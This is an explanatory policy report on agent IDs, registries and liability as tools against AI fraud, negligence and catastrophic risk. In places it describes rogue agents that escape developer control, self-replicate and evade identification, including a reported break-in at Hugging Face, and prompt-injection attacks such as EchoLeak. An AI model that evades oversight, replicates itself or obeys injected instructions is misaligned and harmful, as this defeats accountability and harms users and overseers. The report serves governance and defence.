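# Whether identifying AI agents helps against catastrophic risks or only against ordinary misuse

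## What are agent IDs, and which harms are they meant to address?

An agent ID is an identifier that links an AI agent to information about it and to a person or company responsible for it. Researchers at universities and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, set out the idea in a series of papers beginning in January 2024, when AI systems were starting to search the web, send emails and write code for their users. Supporters expect IDs to help people stop a malfunctioning agent, investigate a fraud, or decide whether to deal with an agent at all. Some also expect IDs to help against far worse harms, such as very large attacks and agents that escape human control. This is disputed, because the people or agents that cause the worst harm may never present an ID.

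### The parties involved

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, paying or running code, with little human direction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A language model that can plan and book a holiday has much more of it than an image classifier, which only gives its output to a person. AI agents are no longer rare. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 report by the network company Cloudflare, which found that non-human traffic made up more than half of all internet traffic and that requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700%.

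One model can run as thousands of agents at once, so an investigator learns very little from the model's name. The useful unit is the instance, one running copy of an agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by a user and a history of interaction, so a chat session is one instance, and regenerating an answer starts another. Two instances of the same model may behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions, an attacker hijacked one of them, or one malfunctioned.

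An instance usually involves several people or companies. Suppose a travel agency runs a booking agent on a model that an AI company hosts, and a customer uses the agent to buy a flight. The travel agency is the operator, which deploys and runs the agent. The customer is the principal, the legal person on whose behalf the agent acts. Often the operator and principal are the same. The term "principal" comes from law and economics, and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* analyzes AI using economists' theory of principal-agent problems, which arise from delegating work to someone else. The AI company is the model provider, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access through accounts. The early papers on IDs call such a company a "deployer". If the travel agency instead downloaded a model and ran it on machines it controlled, the model would be self-hosted, and no provider would see what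 the agent did.

### What an ID adds to accounts, keys and addresses

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which a householder lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the connection has been running through a defence contractor's network. An AI that identified itself as a particular build of the assistant had approved the routing, but nobody claims that AI as theirs.

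The tools that websites use today would not help the FBI much. A user account identifies a customer but does not distinguish between that customer's agents. API keys (secret strings that programs use to prove they may access a service) and OAuth tokens (limited permissions that users grant to programs) normally work for one service only. If a site revokes either one, the agent can continue elsewhere, and neither shows that a sub-agent came from a parent agent on another platform. IP addresses change, and many people can share one. Sometimes the records do not even show that an agent was present. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online login, describes insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, so the decisions are logged under the adjusters' names.

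*IDs for AI Systems* proposes an agent ID to fill these gaps. The ID consists of a unique string, with one portion for the system and one for the instance, and a set of attributes or links to them: documentation of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this agent or were created by it.

An agent ID does not guarantee that the information in it is true. Under current protocols, agents already show each other "agent cards", which state what an agent can do and who operates it, but *AI Identity* (2026) notes that no third party vouches for them, so a malicious operator can put anything on its card. Registries are meant to address this problem. A registry is a body or database that issues or records agent IDs and can link them to a responsible party. Hadfield and colleagues, whose August 2026 design relies on third-party registries, compare the identifier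 to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced through the registry to a legal person. The closest equivalent in force is the European Union's register of AI systems, which is only loosely similar. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it covers only listed high-risk systems, probably a minority of agents, and records that a system and its provider exist without linking the record to anything the system does.

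Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity to mean tying each act to a human principal. They contrast it with "thick" identity, which would identify AI agents themselves as stable actors with their own goals, so that the law could penalise an agent directly. Most ID proposals aim for thin identity.

### Three papers, and what they claimed

The first paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024), proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to address a lack of information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. Chan and colleagues expected identifiers to let people know they were dealing with a machine, let services turn away agents without certain security guarantees, and link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. In their example of a financial scam, a regulator matches the identifier to the agent's record and asks the deployer to investigate or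 shut the agent down.

The same paper also discusses much graver harms, though it does not use the word "catastrophic". It warns that agents as capable as human scientists might help unskilled groups design biological or chemical tools for doing harm, and that malfunctions could affect a whole society once public services and infrastructure depend on agents. It makes modest claims for identification in such cases. It says that enforcers will need a way to find malicious users after they have done harm, and that platforms handling pathogens or dangerous chemicals deserve priority in decisions about where to require identifiers. It also concedes that a malicious actor could build and run an agent privately to avoid detection. In a summary for general readers, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, lead author Alan Chan writes more bluntly that visibility is much harder to get when users run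 agents themselves, and that self-monitoring does not prevent intentional misuse.

*IDs for AI Systems* followed in June 2024 and developed the idea of identifiers for individual instances of AI systems. Its three examples all involve everyday problems rather than catastrophic harm. In one, a malfunctioning agent spams forums and overloads websites until its deployer, alerted through the ID, investigates. In another, a user checks for a certificate that an agent hasn't been hijacked before giving it sensitive information. In the third, police use linked IDs to trace a set of scam calls to the person who launched them. Even in the scam case, Chan and colleagues think IDs might save investigators time compared with tracing IP addresses, but wouldn't necessarily make anything possible that was impossible before. They recommended limited experiments and wanted services to stay open to agents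 without IDs, perhaps at a slower rate.

By January 2025, when Chan, Wei and colleagues published *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the ID had become one component among many. The paper covers tools for attribution (working out which agent, account or person was behind an action), for shaping how agents interact, and for responding when something goes wrong. It pairs the agent ID with "identity binding", which verifies a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions. The pairing is meant to provide accountability, trust between strangers, and evidence for courts. The paper also considers large-scale disruption of digital services and worms that spread between agents, and it acknowledges that some physical harms are irreversible. But it does not offer IDs as the main answer to these dangers. It suggests separate channels for agent traffic, which a service can shut off, as a defence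 against worms. It rates two other tools as most useful against misuse and misaligned agents: oversight layers, which let someone step in before an agent acts, and rollbacks, which reverse what it has done.

The original case for IDs was mostly about accountability in commerce and public life. The 2026 policy literature partly keeps that focus. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, makes traceable identity one of ten principles for managing agents and lists the infrastructure for identifying them under "AI agents in the economy". Hadfield and colleagues went further in August 2026, arguing for IDs partly because of rogue agents, meaning agents that act outside the control and against the intentions of their developer and operator.

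### Two sizes of harm, five kinds of culprit

Ordinary misuse covers fraud, spam, negligence and consumer harm. In a recent example from Chan and colleagues' infrastructure paper, someone took millions of dollars from Spotify by using fake accounts to stream machine-made songs. A court can put a figure on a loss like that and order repayment. Catastrophic harm is so large or irreversible that no later compensation or punishment can make up for it. An ID that only helps to trace the culprit may therefore be enough for ordinary misuse but do very little about catastrophic harm, unless the prospect of being traced deters the culprit or the tracing happens in time to stop the harm.

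The size of the harm and the wish to hide are separate matters, and discussions of IDs often run them together. A petty scammer hides. A respectable company whose agent takes down a power grid by mistake had no reason to hide beforehand. Most of the dispute turns on five cases:

| Case | Who could be held responsible | Who has a reason to hide |
|---|---|---|
| A careless operator | The operator, and the principal if that is someone else | Nobody beforehand; perhaps the operator once the harm is known |
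| A malicious operator using a model provider | The operator; possibly the provider, if it was negligent | The operator, from victims, police and the provider |
| A malicious operator with a self-hosted model | The operator | The operator, with no model provider watching |
| A rogue agent still running on its developer's machines | The developer | The agent, from its developer; the developer too, if it fears for its reputation |
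| A rogue agent on machines nobody responsible controls | Perhaps the developer, or an operator who let the agent get away; nobody now in charge of it | The agent, and anyone who released it on purpose |

The middle column shows who might be held responsible under some set of rules. An ID does not supply those rules, and the infrastructure paper explicitly leaves open how to allocate liability. The last row includes self-replication, in which an agent sets up working copies of itself, including the model, on other machines.

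### The two positions

Those who think agent IDs also help against catastrophic risks do not assume that agents will be honest. Hadfield and colleagues point out that the rogue agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were eventually traced to OpenAI, but that the next ones may not be. A malicious actor could cover its tracks, or an AI with no human principal could try to run on poorly monitored machines. They propose asking for more identification as the stakes rise, for instance before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological material. On this view, the scheme still works if an agent refuses to show an ID, because the agent is then denied access. Arbel and colleagues argue for a different reform, but one of their premises supports this reasoning. They say that an agent needs resources whatever its goal, above all computing power, without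 which it cannot run. According to the infrastructure paper, agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. Banks, cloud companies and laboratories cannot learn to do that in the middle of an emergency, which is a further reason to set up IDs beforehand.

Much of the sceptical case comes from people who support IDs. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), which proposes identifying metadata for agents, expects bad actors to alter identifiers, switch IP addresses and lie about their purpose. Cryptographic signatures make impersonation harder, but a bad actor with its own key can sign a false statement, and a thief can use a stolen key until someone revokes it. The paper compares this to email, where authenticating senders reduced some kinds of abuse but did not end spam or phishing. Chan and colleagues add, in *IDs for AI Systems*, that an owner can lend an ID or pass on things bought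 with it, much as adults buy alcohol for minors. An agent might also avoid the official interface and pose as a human, using forged or stolen documents if a site asks for them.

A sceptic can make a stronger argument about the worst cases, because accountability works only on those who fear the consequences and a lawsuit can't repair a catastrophe. Arbel and colleagues argue that holding humans liable is not enough once capable agents pursue their own goals without asking or telling anyone. In *A critical and timely question*, Esther Dyson supports a bid to run a registry of ".agent" web addresses with strong "Know Your Agent" checks, similar to those banks make on their customers. She describes it as a system for "honorable, public-facing AI agents" and says it won't solve all the dangers. A sceptic would agree with that description and add that honourable agents are not the ones to worry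 about.

Neither side expects a determined evader to volunteer a true ID. They disagree about whether such an evader could do catastrophic damage without needing a service that checks IDs.

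## How would an ID lead from a harmful act to someone who can stop it or answer for it?

Suppose a travel agency runs an agent that buys blocks of airline seats for the agency itself. The agent malfunctions and starts making and cancelling thousands of bookings with one airline. The airline wants to stop the agent now and recover its losses later, but it doesn't know whose agent it is. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system that would let the airline find out. The design came from a workshop on 8 and 9 August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators.

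### The registry design, step by step

Before doing any business, the agent registers with a third-party registry and names its principal, here the travel agency. It can then show a pairwise pseudonymous identifier to each company it deals with. CSF Tools' *IA-4(8): Pairwise Pseudonymous Identifiers*, which reproduces a security control from the US standards agency NIST, defines this identifier as an opaque, unguessable string that an identity provider generates for use with one particular party. The airline and a hotel chain would therefore see different strings for the same agent. Neither string contains the agency's name, and the two companies could not normally match their records to profile the agency's business.

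This privacy makes investigation harder. If one agent attacks forty companies, each sees a different identifier, and only the registry can tell that the identifiers belong to the same agent. Chan and colleagues list detecting harm across several platforms as one use of an agent ID. Under the pairwise design, the registry has to do this. The NIST text allows exceptions if the victims can justify linking their records or if everyone consents.

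The agent also registers an "agent profile" in advance. The profile includes a "bill of materials", which lists the models inside the agent, the evaluations they have undergone and the company that provides the agent. It also identifies the principal, lists the agent's permissions and who approved them, and can include other details, such as a short description of the agent's goal.

The airline can ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the identifier exists, or ask the registry for particular items in the profile. For an ordinary seat, it would probably choose one of the simpler options. For a large transfer, a bank might ask the agent to prove its authorisation or reveal its principal.

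A neutral third party can hold sensitive data in escrow, including the link between identifier and principal, and release some or all of it under legal process if the agent causes harm. The airline would take its booking records and the agent's identifier to a court, and the escrow holder would hand over the name of the travel agency, so the airline would know whom to sue.

Hadfield and colleagues say that all this could begin without new legislation or a new government body, because existing and proposed standards already cover most of the parts. Arbel and colleagues, who propose their own registry, think that voluntary adoption will fall short. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it and had no chance to check its ID. A seller of illegal goods would rather not know who is buying. Many honest businesses would also skip the check, because it costs money and a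 business that didn't check is harder to blame. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents to register before taking economically significant actions and require businesses to check them, perhaps by making a business that fails to check jointly liable. Their objection seems right for catastrophic risks, because a voluntary scheme would leave plenty of businesses that don't check, and an agent or person with something to hide will look for them.

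### Copies, forks and mergers

A licence plate works partly because a car can't duplicate itself. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that if someone copies an AI agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier. The paper distinguishes this replication from migration, in which one agent moves to a new machine and can keep its identity once someone has verified it, and from forking, which creates an independently governed agent that needs a new identity. These may all look the same to an outside company, which sees only a program with a familiar identifier at an unfamiliar address.

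Copies of an agent don't make the responsible person much harder to find as long as the principal made them, since every copy leads back to the same company. They are a bigger problem for someone trying to stop one agent. If seventeen copies share an ID and one malfunctions, revoking the ID also shuts out sixteen that were working properly. Giving each copy its own ID lets the harmless ones carry on, but in a wider failure responders have to find all seventeen. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs that distinguish otherwise identical agents. Hadfield and colleagues want the protocol to track each agent's genealogy and authorisations over time, and to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years.

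Responsibility is harder to assign when agents merge. An agent formed from a bank's agent and a contractor's agent has two lines of descent and perhaps two principals. A good genealogy would show both, but it wouldn't settle whether the bank or the contractor answers for what the merged agent does.

An agent can also change without anyone copying it. *Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps learning can become a different system under the same registered name. The evaluations in its profile may then no longer describe it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* recommends that deployers have agents attested again whenever the agent or its model changes. That would keep the profile current, but only if someone notices the change.

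Arbel and colleagues try to avoid counting agents. In their scheme, the AI that manages a registered entity holds a master key and issues limited tokens to its helpers. One helper might have permission to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank that receives a request checks the token and doesn't need to know whether two helpers are "the same" agent. After an incident, investigators follow the token back through the chain of delegation to the master key, and from there to the human owner. This is probably the most practical answer to copying by agents that stay inside the system, but investigators would have no chain to follow for a copy that leaves without a token.

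### Stolen IDs and careless registries

So far this section has assumed that each agent shows its own ID. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Binding Agent ID* that a cryptographic key proves only possession of the key, not who is operating the agent or whether it is still running the code its owner registered. A thief who copies the travel agency's key can run a different program under the agency's name, and the trace will lead to the agency instead of the thief.

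Lin and colleagues propose a remedy with three parts: a biometric check on the person operating the agent, a blockchain record that ties the agent to its verified owner, and a zero-knowledge proof (a way to prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it) that the running program matches the registered one. They built a prototype and report that verification takes milliseconds. A system like this should catch a thief who substitutes new code. It would not stop an owner who passes the biometric check and then uses the agent to do harm, though the agent could still be traced to that owner. An unauthorised copy of the same program would presumably pass the code check, so the scheme still depends on the biometric check.

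Short-lived credentials are a defence that is easier to put in place. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends credentials that have a defined scope and an expiry time, and that the agent cannot pass on. A stolen credential that lapses after an hour is less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year, but a fast agent can still do a lot in an hour.

The registry itself may be the weak point. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. It claimed to verify the policies but often did not check them, and Edelman reported in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. This is probably because untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate. An agent registry funded by the operators it registers would have a similar incentive to be lenient, and a malicious operator would choose the most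 lenient registry. At worst, people would trust agents because they were registered, even though the registry had not properly checked them.

### Keeping agents out, stopping them, and holding someone responsible

The *Singapore Consensus* separates three purposes of agent IDs: letting the other party verify an agent, supporting intervention when it malfunctions or causes harm, and attributing actions to it afterwards. These depend on different parts of the system and fail in different ways, so whether IDs work depends on the purpose.

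A service can turn away unidentified agents without learning the principal's name, and proposals to restrict agents' access to payments rely on this. But the service has to recognise that it is dealing with an agent. Chan and colleagues note that a company whose customers also use ordinary software can't easily demand an ID from every program, since ordinary software has none, and that CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines) tend to be unreliable.

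Stopping an agent during the harm requires speed and a person with the power to act. The airline needs the registry to revoke the agent's credential or the model provider to switch off the instance, but it doesn't need the travel agency's name. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the process IDs in an operating system, which let an administrator monitor or restrict one running program without touching the rest. Revocation is seriously limited because it only affects services that check the registry. The agent keeps running and can still use every other service. Disclosure under legal process is also far too slow to stop harm in progress. To help in an emergency, a registry would need a faster route, such as passing the airline's alert to the travel agency at once without telling the airline who had received it.

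Holding someone responsible can take months and still be useful, but it requires a name, evidence, a law that assigns responsibility and someone able to pay. The law is unsettled. *AI Identity* reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that existing tort, criminal and contract law does apply to AI companies, but that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread among developers, application builders, deployers and users. Even a perfect trace to the travel agency could therefore start a long dispute between the agency and its model provider. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests deciding in advance which roles carry accountability, so that a victim doesn't have to identify a single culprit afterwards.

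### Why responsibility afterwards is worth least for catastrophic harm

A company can't pay out more than it has. Let *q* be the chance that investigators trace a harm to a company and a court holds it liable, *H* the size of the harm, and *W* everything the company owns. Its expected payment is then

*q* × min(*H*, *W*).

If *q* = 0.75, a company worth $1 billion expects to pay $75 million for a harm of $100 million and $750 million for a harm of $1 billion. For a harm of $100 billion it still expects to pay $750 million, because it can't pay more than it is worth. Once damages would bankrupt the company, the threat of larger damages gives it no additional reason to be careful, however good the tracing is.

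Economists call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it owes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether the leading AI companies would be judgment-proof if courts held them liable for about $20 billion, a figure chosen because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of it. Many operators of agents are far smaller and would become insolvent if they owed a tiny fraction of that sum. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could also cost more than the whole industry could pay. A legal cap on nuclear liability helps victims get paid quickly, but the damage could exceed the compensation available. The entities that Arbel and colleagues propose would also limit compensation, because their owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could make the owners pay more in cases such as fraud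 or inadequate capital.

Holding someone responsible also loses its value as a deterrent when the harm is catastrophic. When police catch a scammer, they prevent the next scam and discourage other people from trying, but after a catastrophe there may be no future harm left to prevent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis of the race to build highly capable AI, considers the extreme case of an existential catastrophe, after which no legal system would survive to collect anything beyond the collateral that a developer had posted beforehand.

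The same paper nevertheless makes a good argument for liability as a deterrent. A developer deciding whether to release a system can't tell whether a failure would be survivable. If survivable failures lead to ruinous lawsuits, the developer has a reason to make the system safer, which also reduces the risk of unsurvivable failures if, as the paper assumes, both kinds have the same cause. This seems plausible for a wealthy, established company. But an ID adds to the deterrent only if the company would otherwise have expected to remain unidentified, and the argument doesn't apply to someone who intends the catastrophe or to an agent with nobody in charge of it.

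### How likely is a trace to succeed?

An ID leads to the responsible person only if the agent presents it, it is genuine and not stolen, the registry links it to the right principal, and someone reaches that principal in time. The chance of a successful trace is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each calculated given that the earlier steps succeeded.

The numbers below are assumptions for illustration. One column describes a careless operator with no plan to hide, and the other describes an operator who tries to avoid being traced.

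| Condition | Careless operator | Evading operator |
|---|---|---|
| The agent presents an ID | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The ID is genuine and not stolen | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| The registry links it to the right principal | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Someone reaches the principal in time | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All four | about 0.75 | about 0.009 |

On these assumptions, tracing succeeds 75% of the time for the careless operator and about 0.9% of the time for the evader. No single step accounts for the difference. If every evader presented an ID and nothing else changed, the evader's rate would rise only to 4.5%. If instead every ID were perfectly linked to its principal, the rate would rise to 3%.

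In practice, making more evaders present IDs would also change the share of those IDs that are genuine. Suppose a new rule makes 80% of evaders present IDs instead of 20%, but all the additional IDs are stolen. The genuine share then falls from 50% to 12.5%, so 10% of evaders present a genuine ID, the same as before. Having to steal an ID may deter some evaders, but the rule hasn't made any of them easier to trace.

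The multiplication leaves out several factors, some of which would make IDs look more useful. It counts an evader who presents no ID as a failed trace, even if a service turned the agent away and no harm occurred. It omits operators who behave better because they expect to be traced. It also covers only a single contact, whereas an attacker who contacts a hundred services gives investigators a hundred opportunities. If each had an independent 0.009 chance of success, the chance of at least one successful trace would be about 0.6. They are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker with one good stolen ID can keep using it. Investigators may also succeed without any ID, by following payments, network records or a model provider's accounts.

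Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. A stolen ID points to an innocent person, who may lose access to services or face an investigation while the culprit carries on. The principal may also be unable to stop the agent when contacted, perhaps because the agent has already passed the work to agents that someone else runs.

For catastrophic harm, the most important point is that the meaning of "in time" depends on what the trace is for. A travel agency that answers its phone the next morning can still compensate the airline. If the agent had been disabling a power grid, the next morning would be too late to stop it, and the careless operator's 0.9 would fall towards zero. The high figure in the left-hand column therefore applies mostly to compensation.

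### The records an investigator needs besides the ID

An investigator can learn from an ID whose agent was involved without learning what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what else the investigator would need, drawing on how safety experts study accidents in fields such as aviation.

The most useful records are activity logs. These should include the instructions the agent received, the web pages and other material it read, its written reasoning, and the actions it took, along with timestamps and identifiers for the user, the session and the model. The identifiers let an investigator match an ID to a particular stretch of activity. The written reasoning can show that the agent planned to cheat or misunderstood a request, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

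Investigators also need documentation of the system, including a log of recent changes in case an update caused the problem. For serious incidents, they may need access to the same version of the model to rerun the events. They need to know which tools the agent used, what permissions it had, how it got them and what errors the tools returned. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds to this list a record of each handoff between agents when several worked together.

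An agent's ID might reveal little by itself about the cause of a harmful act, as a vulnerability called EchoLeak shows. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. If an attacker had used it, Copilot's ID would have been genuine and correctly linked in the registry, but it would have led investigators to the victim's own organisation. They would have needed the email to find the attacker. According to Ezell and colleagues, a proper diagnosis would require logs of the email, the intermediate prompts and the agent's output, as well as documentation of Microsoft's defences. They add that the public advisories left out the sensitive details needed to explain why the agent complied.

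These records may not last long enough. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it had detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. If the airline's court order arrives on day 40, the escrow holder can still name the travel agency, but the model provider may already have deleted the log that shows what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation begins. They recommend a longer initial period when an agent handles purchases or comes across weapon-related material.

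When an operator hosts the model themselves, investigators have no provider to ask. The fullest log, if one exists, is on the operator's machine, where a malicious operator can delete it. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting incident reports from the people and agents who dealt with the agent, but concede that they may have little information to give investigators if the agent was anonymous.

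## What would agent IDs do against fraud, negligence and consumer harm?

Ordinary misuse should be the easiest test for agent IDs, because the harm usually comes in small, repeated amounts and the person or company behind the agent is often able to pay damages. If IDs achieve little against ordinary misuse, they are unlikely to achieve much against more serious harms.

### A malfunctioning agent, with and without a shared ID

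Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that constantly recommends things for its user to buy, watch and read. It works in the background with little supervision from the user, drawing on search engines, discussion forums and other services. Then it malfunctions, either by chance or because of a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants for an agent to read and treat as an instruction). It spams the forums, overloads other services with malformed requests and tries prompt injections on other agents.

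Without IDs, a forum can revoke an agent's API token or block its IP address, but the agent can continue elsewhere, and nobody can tell that forty complaints concern the same agent. The forum could also warn the user, who might shut the agent down. Chan and colleagues see IDs as a backup for when users are careless or run too many agents to supervise.

With a shared ID, each service that notices a problem can block the agent and use the ID to alert the company running the agent, usually the model provider. The company receives several reports about the same instance, investigates, shuts the instance down if necessary and tells the user.

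How much this helps depends mostly on how fast the provider acts. Suppose the agent moves to a new forum every hour and posts 100 spam messages on each before the forum blocks it. With tokens alone, it works through 40 forums and posts 4,000 messages. If the provider switches it off two hours after the third report, it gets through five forums and posts 500. If the provider takes two days, the agent has already been through all 40, so the ID has prevented none of the spam. The forums could stop it sooner by sharing a blocklist, so that one report shuts the agent out everywhere, but then one false report would shut a harmless agent out everywhere too.

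Chan and colleagues concede that providers might not respond. In 2024 they were also unsure how much damage such disruption would do, but there is less reason for doubt now that agents send far more of the internet's traffic.

A shared ID would also help with negligence claims by linking complaints that would otherwise sit unconnected on dozens of forums. The provider would then have a dated file of reports about a single instance, which a court could use to see when the provider learned of the problem and how long it took to act. A careless provider has no reason to remove the ID beforehand, so this evidence should usually exist. The documentation attached to the ID may be less reliable. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 without updating its published safety documentation.

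Fraudsters do have a reason to remove the ID. Police can trace scam calls through linked IDs only if the telephone company received an ID with each call. It won't have received one if the scammer chose a provider that doesn't issue IDs or ran the agents on their own machines. Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company could refuse service to any agent without an ID. They would focus such requirements on services with large effects on the world, such as those that move large sums of money or contact people.

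### Know Your Agent checks in a shop or a public service

A company can refuse agents without IDs only if it can tell that they are agents, and it may not be able to when an agent logs in as its user. Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, therefore has one set of measures for agents that identify themselves and another that works even if they don't.

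Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a train ticket to Leeds by Friday for at most £80. The rail company first checks for the digital signature of the agent's operator, and turns the agent away if there isn't one. It then checks that the customer's permission covers this ticket and hasn't expired or been cancelled. The company also sets its own limits, such as a spending cap, a list of permitted actions, or a requirement that the customer reconfirm anything unusual or irreversible. If the request fails any of these checks, the company declines it and gives a reason. Otherwise, it sells the ticket and sends the customer a receipt, so that the customer can see and challenge what the agent did.

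The same steps could apply when an agent appeals a parking fine or applies for benefits, but Loosemore doesn't know whether a method that suits payments will work for these tasks. A price cap is easy to write down and check, but it is much harder to state in advance what an agent may say about someone's health or income. A false statement in a benefits claim may also be harder to undo than buying the wrong ticket.

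Many agents may never reach the signature check. An agent that operates the customer's own browser or phone may send the same cookies, account details and device signals as the customer would. Bot-detection software may sometimes flag likely automation, but it can't reliably establish that the customer authorised it. Loosemore concludes that a service should treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human is acting. When software provides no evidence of identity, limits on the action itself protect the service. ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system* reports that an Estonian working group also wants the limits built into the systems that receive an agent's requests.

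In ordinary commerce, IDs may be more useful for giving honest agents access than for stopping dishonest ones. A bank can cap transfers to new recipients and confirm large ones with the customer without using IDs, and the cap works whether the customer, an agent or a thief is making the transfer. IDs would probably help mainly by letting the bank vary these limits. A bank that can't tell its customers from their agents has to impose the same caps and confirmations on everyone. If an agent proves who runs it and what the customer allowed, the bank can let it do more, and knows whom to contact when something goes wrong.

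Some problems remain even when every agent is honest and properly authorised. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. The cases he found involved people using AI, not agents acting alone, but agents could make the problem worse. If each objection came from a real homeowner who wanted to file it, identity checks would let them all through, and the municipality would still have to process them.

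### What payment networks have built

Payments are further along than public services. *The Three Levels*, a position paper on agent security, reports that in March 2026 Mastercard open-sourced Verifiable Intent, a protocol it developed with Google to create a tamper-resistant record of agents' transactions. According to AgentLair (2026), a software vendor, Verifiable Intent and Google's AP2 protocol are feeding into work on shared standards at FIDO, an industry body for secure login.

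Loosemore describes how the early payment schemes might combine a signed instruction from the customer, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record. The restriction probably provides much of the protection against theft. If the agent buying the train ticket holds a payment code that works only at the rail company, only until Friday and only up to £80, a thief who copies the code can't do much with it. The signed instruction matters more in a dispute, when the customer denies having asked for the ticket and the bank has to decide who bears the loss.

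Loosemore thinks these schemes show "that this can work, not that the problem is solved". To show that the schemes reduce fraud, a payment network would have to compare losses on purchases that used the new checks with losses on similar purchases that didn't. It would also have to find out whether fraudsters had moved elsewhere, such as back to ordinary card payments, because fraud on agent purchases could then fall while total losses stayed the same. Early figures could also mislead, because agents were paying autonomously only "at the margins" when Loosemore wrote in August 2026, and the first customers to let an agent spend their money are unlikely to be typical.

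Banks also need a way to stop an agent once they know it has gone wrong. ComplexDiscovery reports that US federal supervisors are asking banks whether they can track and audit AI agents' decisions, and how they would shut the agents down.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia is trying to put a form of agent ID into law. In June 2026, its prime minister, Kristen Michal, announced that the country would create official digital identities for agents (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*). The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* presents this mainly as a way to limit what agents can do, so that people don't have to give an AI assistant access to all their rights, services and data. An agent with a separate identity could have permission only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or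 spend up to a fixed amount.

*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) says that Estonia's plan for bots is modest and that some newspapers misreported it as giving them legal rights. Every Estonian resident already has an eleven-digit personal code, which government registers, banks and pharmacies use to label their records. The code isn't secret, and a thief who learns it gains nothing without the person's ID card or phone and the PINs. Estonians also use these codes to delegate. An accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights the company granted her, and the tax authority can see that she isn't the owner, what she may do and when her permission ends. If the owner gives the same job to an agent, the tax authority sees only the owner.

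Giving a personal view of the design under discussion in August, Ilves describes a second code for each person, in the same format but from a visibly different number series. The owner would attach permissions to it and let agents act through it. The owner's agents would share the code, because one person might run dozens and replace them often. This would be a good way to restrict agents' powers, but it would help less with the malfunctioning agent described earlier, because the provider couldn't tell from the code which of the owner's agents to investigate.

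Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government narrowed its initial plan, which would have let both people and companies register agents, with several agents per person. Under the draft law, only individuals can register at first, with one agent each, and the government will assess the results before going further. A shared register would hold the agents' codes, and authorities could look up the person behind an agent. Starting small is sensible for an untested system, but it leaves out companies, whose careless agents could harm thousands of customers at once. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, had herself argued for closing an "accountability gap" in business use in the headline of her article *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026).

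Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections to the draft. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it as written. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registering an agent does nothing by itself to make it secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a national ID card does. If the agent were less secure than the card and its owner gave it broad authority, a thief could attack the agent instead, and the country's overall security would get worse.

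Estonia's data protection regulator also asked what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery. An entry would presumably show that a person had registered a code, but it would not show that the program using the code belonged to that person or that the person had approved what the program did. Ilves himself compares the existing personal code to an address rather than a lock. Cybernetica's complaint is essentially that the draft gives agents an identifier without the security to go with it.

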